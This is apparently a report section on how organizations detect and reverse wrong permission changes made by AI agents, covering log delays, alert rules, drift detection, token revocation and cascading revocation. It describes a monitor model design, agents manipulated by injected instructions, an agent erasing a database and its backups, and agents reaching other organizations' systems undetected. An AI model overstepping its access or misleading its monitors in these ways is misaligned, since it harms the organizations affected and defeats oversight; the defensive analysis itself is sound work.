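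That checker is itself a Claude model, so its independence comes from limits on what it reads. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and found that putting this material back made the checker worse at catching agents that overstepped. Parkinson and colleagues similarly recommend that the explanation shown to human approvers come from facts the permission system holds, such as the task and the access requested, because a malicious instruction may control the agent's own account of events. They also note that approvals rarely take into account the access the agent already has, so a series of small requests can add up to a dangerous combination.

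A company could also let a reviewing agent refuse changes but not approve them. The agent's mistakes would then delay work without giving anyone access. The delays could be severe if the agent were as strict as some of the reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions*.

Human approval should be reserved for changes that widen access, because reviewers have limited attention. If an agent makes 600 changes an hour and a person spends one minute on each, reviewing them takes ten hours. If only 30 go beyond what a preset policy allows and the person reviews just those, the work takes half an hour and stays below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. Anthropic says its checker doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

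"Widening" has to include both new grants and indirect changes, such as a new credential or an edited tag. The approver should be someone who knows why the access is needed and whose own work isn't waiting for it. For Alice's folder, the right approver is more likely to be the folder's owner than the administrator who runs the agent.

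## How quickly can a wrong permission change be noticed?

Even careful approvers let some wrong changes through, so an organization also has to notice mistakes after they take effect. Suppose its onboarding agent wrongly removes an accountant from the payroll group and makes a new analyst a payroll administrator, although her ticket asked only for read access. The accountant calls the help desk within minutes. The analyst can open the reports she needs, so she has no reason to call anyone and may never find out that she can also change salaries.

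Excess access doesn't make itself noticed by crashing or slowing a system, as other configuration errors can, Xiang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics*. To find the analyst's extra access, the organization has to monitor the change or regularly check who can do what.

### From the change to the log

For an alert to work, the platform must record the change and send the record to a log. A rule must then pick out that record and notify the person or program that must decide whether the change was right.

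Cloud services record a permission change almost immediately but take longer to deliver the log entry. The forensics blogger ogmini (2025), in *David Cowen Sunday Funday Challenge*, gave a test user the Password Administrator role in Microsoft Entra and refreshed the audit log until the change appeared. The entry showed the correct time but arrived late. For CloudTrail, AWS's log of activity in customers' accounts, *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay, which AWS does not guarantee. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, checked that average against a week of deliveries to the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. Microsoft publishes a range for Azure's activity log, and the range used here comes from the edition of its guide for customers in China. Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center* gives a figure that includes the time taken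 to match the event to a rule.

| Log | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average | AWS |
| AWS CloudTrail | About 2.5 minutes on average, 99% within just over 5 | Cox, one company's accounts |
| Microsoft Entra audit log | About 1 minute | ogmini, a single role change |
| Azure activity log | 3 to 20 minutes | Microsoft |
| Google Cloud threat detection | Generally under 15 minutes | Google Cloud |

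Cox's data suggest that AWS starts a five-minute timer when an event arrives and delivers everything it has collected when the timer runs out. In a quiet region, a single change therefore waits nearly the full five minutes. Fewer than one event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox found no explanation. If that rate held for an agent making 600 changes an hour, up to one record every five hours would take more than ten minutes to arrive.

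Logs can take much longer to arrive when logging has just been turned on. Microsoft tells customers to expect up to three days before Entra's activity logs first appear in an Azure workspace. A company that starts an agent and its logging on the same day might not learn of the agent's first mistakes until days later.

An agent can also delay the evidence of its own error. If it wrongly changes the permissions on the storage that receives CloudTrail's log files, AWS can't deliver them. AWS keeps trying for 30 days, but the company can't read those files until someone corrects the permissions.

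### From the log to a decision

An alert rule can miss a change even after the record of that change arrives. Microsoft describes how this happens in Sentinel, its service for collecting logs and raising alerts. Suppose a rule runs every five minutes and searches for events from the previous five. A change happens at minute 4, but its record arrives at minute 6. The run at minute 5 is too early to find the record, and the run at minute 10 excludes it because the change is by then six minutes old, so no alert is sent.

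Sentinel's near-real-time rules avoid this by searching by when a record arrived. According to Microsoft, they run every minute on a two-minute delay. With the delay in Azure's activity log, an alert arrives roughly 5 to 23 minutes after the change. A customer can have at most 50 such rules, and a rule that matches more than 30 events produces 29 individual alerts and one summary. If an agent changed 200 group memberships in a minute, most would appear only in the summary, where one wrong change would be easy to overlook.

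AWS customers can react to permission changes with EventBridge, a service that passes events to other programs. AWS describes rules that match IAM operations by name. Like lists of forbidden permissions, these rules miss any operation their author left out. A rule for attaching policies won't react when an agent adds someone to a group. A rule limited to IAM events won't react to a changed server tag, because servers belong to a different service.

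The rule also has to be in a region that receives the events. According to AWS, IAM events go only to us-east-1, so the same rule in another region never runs unless the customer forwards the events there. A company can find such gaps by making a harmless test change and checking whether the alert arrives.

The final decision on an alert can take longer than all the earlier steps. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that a Google agent cut the review of an alert from 30 minutes to 60 seconds. This is a vendor's claim, and a fast review can still be wrong. Speed matters when the agent under review keeps working. At ten changes a minute, an agent makes 50 changes during a five-minute delivery delay and another 300 during a 30-minute review. A cap on the number of changes would stop it without waiting for an alert.

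People can't review every change, so immediate alerts make the most sense for changes that could lead to further access or hide mistakes, such as new credentials for other accounts, edits to permission ceilings or approver groups, and changes to logging. Reviewing a sample may be enough for routine membership changes.

### Comparing live permissions with approved ones

Each alert covers a single event, so a company that misses one may not get another about the same change. *Drift detection* compares current permissions with an approved description, often the files a deployment pipeline applies. If the approved list has three payroll administrators and the live group has four, the tool reports the fourth, even if the original alert failed.

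The comparison can only catch changes that differ from the approved file. If the agent gets the analyst's name accepted into that file, the live group matches it and the tool reports no drift. With just-in-time access, the tool reports legitimate leases as drift, because each one differs from the permanent settings. It also needs a list of active leases, or it will produce so many false alarms that people stop reading them.

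NHIMG, an industry group concerned with non-human identities, says there is no universal standard for drift detection. It suggests prioritizing the identities that could cause the most damage, including those of deployment pipelines. AWS recommends automated drift detection for agents but doesn't say how often it should run. It warns against keeping the annual review schedule that companies use for employees, because agents' permissions can drift much faster as teams add tools and prompts.

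### Scanning for exposed resources

Other tools look for resources that the wrong people can reach. AWS says its IAM Access Analyzer examines a new or changed policy within about 30 minutes, though this can take up to six hours for one kind of storage access point. If log delivery fails, the tool may not examine the change until its next periodic scan, which happens within 24 hours.

This scan looks for access by outsiders. It treats everyone in the customer's chosen account or organization as trusted, so it wouldn't report the analyst's access. AWS offers a separate analyzer that checks daily for access to selected databases and file stores from within an organization. Google Cloud's scans for external exposure, which are in preview, run about every 12 hours.

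A periodic scan can miss an exposure that ends before the next scan begins. If the exposure starts at a random time and is shorter than the interval, then

Chance of detection = length of exposure ÷ time between scans

A daily scan has a one-in-12 chance of catching a two-hour exposure like the one at Meta, and a one-in-three chance of catching a wrong grant with an eight-hour lease. Short leases limit the damage from each mistake but make the agent's mistakes harder to discover, and it may repeat them every day. To catch them, the company has to keep and examine records of expired grants as well as current ones.

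### Inferring a change from its use

Xiang and colleagues built P-DIFF, a program that looks for changes in who actually gets access. It learns a system's rules from the access log, which lists requests and whether the system allowed them. It also keeps a history of each rule, so it can record that a folder was closed until May and open afterwards. When the system allows a request that the learned rules would deny, P-DIFF alerts an administrator to check whether the change was intentional. This works whether the new access came from a group, a tag or a code edit.

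Xiang and colleagues tested P-DIFF on five systems, where it detected 93 of 99 changes and raised 12 false alarms. On Wikipedia, it found all 25 changes in about four days of logs without a false alarm. The Wikipedia changes were real, but the researchers generated changes at random for the other four systems because nobody had kept a history of the real ones.

P-DIFF can't detect new access until somebody uses it. If the analyst never opens the salary editor, P-DIFF won't detect that she can, and if a thief using her account is the first to open it, the alert comes only when the thief does so. The method also requires logs that record refusals, and two of the nine programs that Xiang and colleagues examined don't log whether they allowed a request. P-DIFF is better suited to working out afterwards which change let someone in, which it did correctly for 283 of 303 requests.

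### Microsoft's staged rollout

Introducing a change gradually gives people time to notice a mistake before it affects everyone. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes an agent for sign-in rules that works this way. A new policy for all users starts in report-only mode. The agent then proposes five phases, starting with small groups that the policy should affect little and ending with larger, riskier ones.

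An administrator can edit the plan and decides when to start each phase. Microsoft's system enforces a copy of the policy for the groups reached so far, while the original stays in report-only mode and collects data on everyone. If the copy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during a phase, the rollout pauses automatically, the copy goes back to report-only mode, and the administrator receives a report on why the sign-ins failed.

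This is a sensible safeguard against large lockouts, but it can miss small ones. Suppose a phase covers 500 people who sign in equally often, and the policy locks out a team of 40. The policy blocks 8% of sign-ins, which is too few to stop the rollout, although the team will at least complain.

The trigger can't detect excess access. Suppose the new policy should require a second sign-in factor from everyone, but the agent exempts all contractors by mistake. The exemption means fewer sign-ins are blocked, so the faulty policy gets through each phase more easily than a correct one would. An organization would need a second trigger based on requests that should fail. For example, after each phase a test contractor account could try to sign in without the second factor, and the rollout would stop if it succeeded.

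Ordinary grants could use the same safeguard. After the onboarding agent's first few changes, a test account with the same group memberships as the new analyst could try to edit a dummy salary record. If the edit succeeded, the company would learn of the mistake before the agent repeated it for the other new analysts.

### The agent, the person and the task

The reviewer of an alert needs to know why the change happened. Making the analyst a payroll administrator might be correct if her ticket included that request. A useful log entry identifies the agent, the person it was working for and the task, so the reviewer can compare the change with the request.

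Log entries for an agent's actions often don't identify the agent. Agents built in customer-management and project-tracking software often run on employees' credentials, according to *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026), so the log shows the employee's name. A reviewer who finds an error under that name has no reason to check the agent's other work.

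AWS recommends that an agent working for a user keep its own identity and also carry a signed statement of the user's identity in its token. Neither identity reveals the task, so the system that issues the permission, rather than the agent, should add the ticket number. A confused or manipulated agent could cite the wrong ticket.

A survey published in October 2026 by the security company Illumio suggests that about half of organizations couldn't fully trace an agent's mistake. It covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Of these, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). At least 21% of organizations have therefore delegated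 such decisions without being able to audit everything their agents do.

Illumio sells products that limit what a compromised system can reach, so it benefits from alarming results. The percentages also depend on the wording. When asked whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data, 84% of respondents said yes. The narrower question of whether they could audit every action is more relevant here, because a single missing record could be the record of the wrong grant. However, being able to audit an action doesn't mean anyone does so promptly.

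### How long do errors last before someone notices?

There appear to be no published measurements of how long permission errors by agents or people go unnoticed. The nearest figures come from surveys that security vendors paid for. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes one that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for Cequence among 202 IT and security leaders. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026), 32.2% reported detecting and stopping an overreaching agent automatically within minutes, and 54.5% reported doing so manually within hours.

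Yet 46% couldn't fully track what their agents had done in the past 30 days. If everyone answered both questions, at least about a third of respondents reported stopping agents within minutes or hours but lacked a complete record of the agents' actions. Their reported times may be accurate for the cases they noticed, but they can't know how many cases they missed.

A Trellix survey of 600 chief information security officers found that detecting and responding to insider risks from AI agents in general takes a combined average of 15 hours (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). An excessive grant that causes no visible trouble could last far longer.

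General breach statistics are a poor measure of how quickly a wrong permission change is noticed. Xiang and colleagues cite a report that US companies take 206 days on average to detect a data breach, but a breach begins when an intruder gets in, which may be long after the wrong change. If an agent makes a wrong grant in January, an intruder uses it in June and the company notices in December, the breach has gone undetected for six months and the error for eleven. These averages also include breaches with other causes, such as stolen passwords, and leave out wrong grants that nobody exploited.

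Companies may struggle to get better figures from their existing tools. Wachdorf and Champlin (2026), in *Measuring and Tracking Detection Latency to Uplevel SecOps*, say many security products lack built-in measurements that reliably link when an event happened to when it was detected. A company could instead give a test account a harmless but unauthorized permission every month and time how long someone takes to question it. It should time the removal separately, because that change also takes time to reach every system.

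## How quickly and how completely can a wrong permission change be undone?

Suppose a reviewer discovers that the new analyst is in the payroll administrators group, although her ticket was only for read access. An administrator removes her, and the member list is correct within seconds. She may still be able to change salaries for hours, because some systems haven't received the correction or still accept a token she obtained earlier. This is *residual access*, access that still works after the grant for it has been removed. Removing her from the group also doesn't reverse any salary changes already made through her account.

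Undoing a wrong permission change means restoring the record of who has access, stopping the access, and repairing whatever people or programs did with it. Restoring the record can take seconds, but stopping the access can take a day, and some of the damage may be permanent.

### An upper bound on exposure

The longest time that a wrong grant can remain usable is roughly

Exposure = time to notice + time to decide + time for the reversal to spread + remaining life of tokens already issued

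The last term matters because many services accept a token until it expires, without checking whether its holder's access has changed. In the worst case, the holder obtains a token just before the reversal arrives and can use it for the token's full lifetime.

The delays depend on the provider and on what the agent changed. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, an edited policy typically takes effect in two minutes but can take seven or longer. A change to group membership typically takes several minutes but can take hours or longer. Removing someone from a group is generally slower than adding them, so a wrong grant made through a group may take longer to withdraw than it took to make.

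AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* says that IAM changes, including changes to tags, take time to reach all AWS data centers, but it gives no maximum delay. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that permissions are checked at every request, so removing a permission from a role also removes it from sessions that have already started. But if the agent mistakenly let the analyst take on a payroll role, withdrawing that right doesn't end a session she has already started. These sessions last one hour by default and can last up to 12 hours.

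A change to an Azure role assignment takes up to 10 minutes to take effect. Programs that get their permissions through a group can keep them much longer after someone removes them. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* says that Azure stores these programs' tokens for around 24 hours and that customers can't force an earlier refresh. Microsoft recommends giving such programs permissions directly if changes need to work quickly.

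The table assumes that the company notices the mistake after an hour and takes another half hour to decide what to do. It combines the last two terms of the formula because providers often publish a single figure for both.

| Wrong grant | Reversal | Delay after the reversal | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud policy | Edit the policy | 7 minutes, possibly longer | About 1 hour 37 minutes |
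| Azure role | Remove the role | Up to 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Azure program added to a group | Remove it from the group | About 24 hours | About 25.5 hours |
| Microsoft 365 user added to a group | Remove the user | Up to a day | 25.5 hours |
| Microsoft 365 user added to a group | Remove the user and revoke their sessions | Up to 15 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Person allowed to use an AWS role | Withdraw that right | Up to 12 hours | 13.5 hours |
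| Person allowed to use an AWS role | Withdraw that right and revoke the role's sessions | About 30 seconds | About 1.5 hours |

These totals are estimates rather than guarantees, because Google Cloud allows for longer delays and AWS sets no limit on how long a change takes to spread.

For mistakes that a company finds late, the delay after the reversal hardly matters. If a quarterly review finds the analyst's access after 90 days, another 24 hours adds about 1% to the time it was open. Some unauthorized access lasts that long. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems, one of which went undetected for months. A company that finds mistakes this late would gain more from faster detection than from tokens that expire sooner.

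The delay matters more when the company notices quickly or when an agent holds the access. At ten actions a minute, an agent could take 14,400 actions during a 24-hour delay. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent can make its first mistake worse by acting on it. The company should therefore stop the agent before correcting its changes.

### Cutting tokens short

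Microsoft's method for ending access early is *continuous access evaluation*. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Microsoft Entra notifies subscribed services such as Exchange and SharePoint. The next time the user's software presents its token, the service rejects it. The software then has to request a new token from Entra, which checks the user again. Microsoft aims for this to happen almost immediately but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

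Only certain events trigger these notices, including disabling an account, resetting its password and revoking its sessions. Removing someone from a group isn't one of them, which is why the table has two rows for Microsoft 365. An administrator who only corrects the group may wait a day for the correction to take effect. Guest accounts don't get the fast route. Someone editing a shared document may also keep access until they close it.

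Because of these notices, Microsoft lets the tokens last up to 28 hours instead of about one. It says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) is more cautious about the longer lifetimes. Microsoft's argument holds for events that trigger a notice, but when correcting a wrong group membership, the administrator also has to remember to revoke the sessions.

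Disabling an agent's whole account may cut off its access faster than removing one permission. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) describes a feature that does this for program accounts. When an administrator disables or deletes a supported account, it can lose access to Microsoft Graph within minutes instead of the usual 60 to 90. Disabling the account also stops the agent's legitimate work, but that is usually acceptable while people find out what the agent did.

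AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a new policy to a role. The policy denies everything to anyone whose session began before that moment or within about the next 30 seconds. If 20 agents share the role, stopping one of them interrupts all 20. The policy doesn't block a session started a minute later, so the administrator also has to withdraw the wrong grant to keep the agent from signing in again.

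An agent that can edit its own role's policies might also remove the denial. An organization-wide policy would be safer because the agent can't change it. The procedure in AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* uses such a policy to cut off a single user, but assumes the customer put it in place beforehand.

Other software has the same problem with old tokens. HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot the missing Identity Policies in Vault with OIDC Authentication* describes a user whose group gives her administrator rights in Vault, a program for storing secrets. After an administrator removes her from the group in the company's sign-in system, her existing Vault token remains valid, and Vault updates her membership only when she next signs in. A company that corrects one central directory should also list every system that issues its own tokens.

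An incident at the cloud provider can delay a reversal. In December 2023, according to AWS notices copied in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023), new changes to IAM users, credentials, roles and policies took longer than usual to spread, while existing permissions worked normally. During such an incident, a wrong grant that has already taken effect keeps working until the delayed correction reaches it.

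### Why restoring yesterday's settings can fail

Restoring an earlier copy of the permissions seems like the obvious repair, but it also reverses correct changes made since then. Suppose that payroll administrators can edit their own group's member list, and the following happens in one morning:

- 9:00: The agent wrongly adds the analyst to the group.
- 9:20: The analyst adds a contractor.
- 9:40: A manager removes an employee who has left the company.
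- 10:00: The agent correctly adds a new payroll clerk.

At 10:30 the company discovers the mistake. It could restore the 8:59 copy of the group or reverse only the 9:00 change, but either would give the wrong result.

| Person | Restore the 8:59 copy | Reverse only the 9:00 change | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Out | Out | Out |
| Contractor | Out | In | Out |
| Former employee | In | Out | Out |
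| New clerk | Out | In | In |

To undo a wrong permission change correctly, the company has to work out which later changes depended on it. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) solves a version of this problem for an IBM database in which users could pass permissions on to each other. In this database, withdrawing a grant must leave the permissions "as if" the grant had never occurred, so the system also withdraws any later grants that depended on it. This is known as *cascading revocation*.

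One database method records the time of every grant. When someone loses a grant, the database finds the earliest remaining grant that gives them the same permission and lets them pass it on. It withdraws every grant of that permission they made before that time, then repeats the process for each person who loses a grant as a result.

One of their examples, with names added, shows why the timing of grants matters. Ben gives Xena permission to delete records at minute 20. She passes it on to Yusuf at minute 25, and Carla gives Xena the same permission at minute 30. Ben withdraws his grant at minute 35. Xena can still delete records because of Carla's grant, but Yusuf can't, because at minute 25 Xena had only Ben's permission to pass on.

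The grant times also prevent people from preserving each other's access. If the analyst had passed a permission to the contractor and the contractor had passed it back, each would appear to have a second source for it. Because the contractor's grant came later, the database would withdraw both grants.

Cloud groups and roles generally don't record which grant made another one possible, so an administrator has to reconstruct the chain of grants from logs. Griffiths and Wade suggest letting users label a grant, so that withdrawing it also removes the grants passed on under the same label, even if the person who passed them on also has the permission from another source. This would suit agents, because a company could use the agent's task number as the label and remove all the grants from one bad task together.

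Automatic cascades can also do harm. If an agent wrongly made someone an approver and that person then correctly approved access for 30 colleagues, a full cascade would lock out all 30. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a type of withdrawal that doesn't cascade. For agents' mistakes, a reasonable compromise would be to suspend powerful dependent grants immediately and have a person review the ordinary ones.

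The company also has to remove the analyst before the contractor, because otherwise she could add the contractor back. Even after her removal, she might keep enough access to do so for some time. The company should therefore check the group right after the repair and again when the longest delay has passed.

**New credentials** can keep working after these fixes. If the contractor used the wrong access to create a permanent access key for another account, correcting the group doesn't disable the key. Neither does AWS's session revocation, which applies only to temporary credentials. Someone has to search the logs for every credential created during the exposure and cancel the ones that shouldn't exist.

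Deleting an agent can leave parts of it behind. Microsoft warns that when a customer deletes an agent's identity or the blueprint behind it, any user accounts created for the agent remain in the directory. Nobody can sign in with these accounts, but they don't appear as disabled, and an administrator has to delete them by hand. Azure also keeps a program's role assignments after the program's identity is deleted. The leftover accounts and assignments don't give anyone access by themselves, but they make it harder to tell whether a cleanup is complete.

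### When old permissions meet new content

The order of changes to permissions and to the content they protect also matters. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that checks permissions for Google services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. The system keeps copies of its permission records in data centers around the world, and a copy can be slightly out of date.

Pang and colleagues give an example of what they call the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add new material to it. If the system checks Bob's access against an old copy of the permissions, Bob can read the new material.

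Zanzibar prevents it with a small token that contains a timestamp. When Charlie saves the new material, Drive stores this token with it. Whenever someone asks to read that version, Drive sends the token to Zanzibar, which must use permissions at least as recent as the timestamp, and these include Bob's removal. Zanzibar can still use a nearby copy of the permissions if that copy is recent enough, which lets it answer more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

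This protects the new version of the document but doesn't guarantee that Bob immediately loses access to the old one. If a platform lacks this safeguard, a company that has just removed the analyst from a payroll folder should wait for the change to spread before putting new payroll files there.

### Two outages as evidence on speed

Companies rarely publish timelines for undoing a wrong grant, but Cloudflare and Google have published them for two outages that began with a permission or policy change. No AI agent caused either outage.

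Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, its chief executive, Prince (2025), explains that engineers changed permissions on a database so that users could see details of tables they already had access to. The change worked as intended, but a program that listed the columns of one table now received duplicates. The program used this list to build an input file for a machine-learning model that detects bots. The file grew past a limit of 200 entries, and the software that read it crashed across the network.

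Google's outage on June 12, 2025, began with a policy for managing quotas (limits on how much customers can use). According to the company's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the policy contained blank fields, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. The software that checks each request couldn't handle the blanks and crashed in every region.

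| Event | Cloudflare (UTC) | Google Cloud (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 11:05 | About 10:45 |
| Failures begin | 11:20 to 11:28 | 10:49 |
| Cause identified | 13:37, after about 2.5 hours | Within 10 minutes |
| Main fix in place | 14:30, after nearly 3.5 hours | Within 40 minutes |
| Full recovery | 17:06, after 6 hours | Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region |

Google's recovery time depends on what one counts. The figure in the table is for the system that checks requests, and some Google products recovered later. Google's first report, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), gives the failures' start time and a total duration of three hours. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists the incident as open for nearly seven and a half hours.

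Google found the cause faster partly because its software failed everywhere at once. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, and every five minutes the program produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database it used. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. A gradual rollout limits the damage from a mistake but can make the cause harder to find.

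Cloudflare fixed its problem by restoring an older copy of the file, and Google fixed its own with an off switch that its engineers had built in when they added the faulty code two weeks earlier. Neither fix reversed the original change, and having a prepared way to stop the harm was more useful than having a way to undo the change.

Both companies also had trouble during recovery. In Google's largest regions, restarting many tasks at once overloaded a database. At Cloudflare, a backlog of sign-in attempts made its customer dashboard unreliable again for about 50 minutes. Revoking every session in a large company could cause a similar rush of sign-ins, so administrators should revoke sessions in batches unless they suspect an intruder.

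Google now plans to copy such data gradually, with time to detect problems. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks whether inconsistency between regions could then cause a future outage. Applying permission changes gradually would also slow down urgent removals as well as mistakes, so a company could introduce new grants slowly and keep a faster route for emergency removals.

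Google also plans to let requests through when the checking software fails. That is sensible for quotas, but for permissions it would give people access whenever the check failed.

These timelines probably understate how long it takes to undo excess access. Customers noticed both failures within minutes and both companies had expert engineers working on them immediately, whereas nobody would have reported the analyst's access.

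### Backups and emergency accounts

Some platforms keep part of the history needed to undo a wrong permission change. When a customer edits one of its own managed policies, AWS saves the edit as a new version instead of overwriting the old one. But an earlier version of a policy doesn't record who belonged to a group, which tags were on a server or which credentials existed, so a useful backup has to cover everything that determines access.

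It is usually better to compare a backup with the current permissions and restore only the wrong entries, because restoring everything would also undo legitimate changes made since the backup, such as access granted to a new clerk. Restoring everything makes sense if an agent has destroyed most of the directory. The agent must also be unable to alter the backups. One coding agent erased a car-rental software company's database and its backups together.

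Some deletions can't be undone, even with a good backup. AWS shows the secret part of an access key only once, when a customer creates the key. If an agent deletes a key, the company has to create a new one and update every program that used the old one. Restoring access can also be slow. After an administrator re-enables a disabled Microsoft account, access to SharePoint and Teams typically takes 15 minutes to return, and access to Exchange takes 35 to 40.

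Some vendors sell tools that they say can undo an agent's actions. A company could test one by making the four changes to the payroll group and adding a new access key in a copy of its directory, then running the tool. The tool would pass if it removed the analyst, the contractor and the key, kept the other two changes, and left no working tokens.

A company also needs a way in when a mistake locks out its administrators. During Cloudflare's outage, most people couldn't sign in to the customer dashboard, although those already signed in to Cloudflare's access service kept their sessions. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Global Outage Traced to Internal Database Change* (2025) reports that Cloudflare's own team lost access to an internal dashboard. During Google's outage, its status page was also down, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

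Emergency accounts should depend as little as possible on the systems they exist to repair. No agent should be able to change their passwords, group memberships or exemptions from sign-in rules, directly or through a deployment pipeline. In AWS, they also need their own role, because revoking a shared role's sessions would cut off the person making the repair. Regular drills would show whether the accounts still work and how long a repair takes.

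### What can't be undone

Correcting the permissions can't make someone forget what they have read. Griffiths and Wade's method isn't designed to stop an authorized user from copying data to people who shouldn't have it. If the analyst downloaded the salary list, the company can ask her to delete it but can't confirm that no other copy exists. An agent might also have saved the data in its memory or sent it to another agent, so the company would need to search those places too.

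Exposed passwords and keys are easier to deal with because the company can replace them. If a wrong grant exposed 30 secrets for two hours, the company should replace all of them except any that reliable logs show nobody opened. Replacing them stops future use of the old secrets but doesn't reverse anything an intruder has already done with them.

The company can restore destroyed records only up to its last good backup. If it backs up payroll every night and an agent deletes the database at 4 p.m., it will have to reconstruct that day's changes from emails, forms and people's memories. Other effects reach outside the company. If the bank has already paid an employee too much, for example, the company will have to ask the employee to return the money.
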